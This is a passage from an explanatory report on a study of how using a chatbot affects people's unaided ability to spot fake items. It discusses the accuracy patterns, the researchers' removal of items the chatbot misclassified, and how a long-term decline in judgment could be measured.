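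Accuracy fell almost entirely on fake items and stayed about the same on real ones. If people had become more inclined to call everything real, their accuracy on real items should have risen. The pattern looks more like a reduced ability to tell fake from real, although it would also appear if the fake items happened to be harder in the later sessions.

The chatbot was also unusually reliable because, before the study, the researchers removed the six of 55 items it had misclassified. An ordinary assistant would probably help less than the 21-point gain suggests.

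Rani and colleagues also looked for conversational habits that were associated with better unaided judgment. Participants whose chatbot asked guiding questions tended to detect more fake items on their own afterwards. The researchers did not assign this style at random, and it was one of many they compared, so the association needs a separate test.

The line above uses the accuracy of people who had no assistant during a single session. If regular use weakens unaided judgment, the same people might do worse alone after months with an assistant, which would make the assistant look more helpful than it was when they started. To measure any such decline, researchers would need to randomly assign some people to go without an assistant for the whole period, then test both groups unaided.
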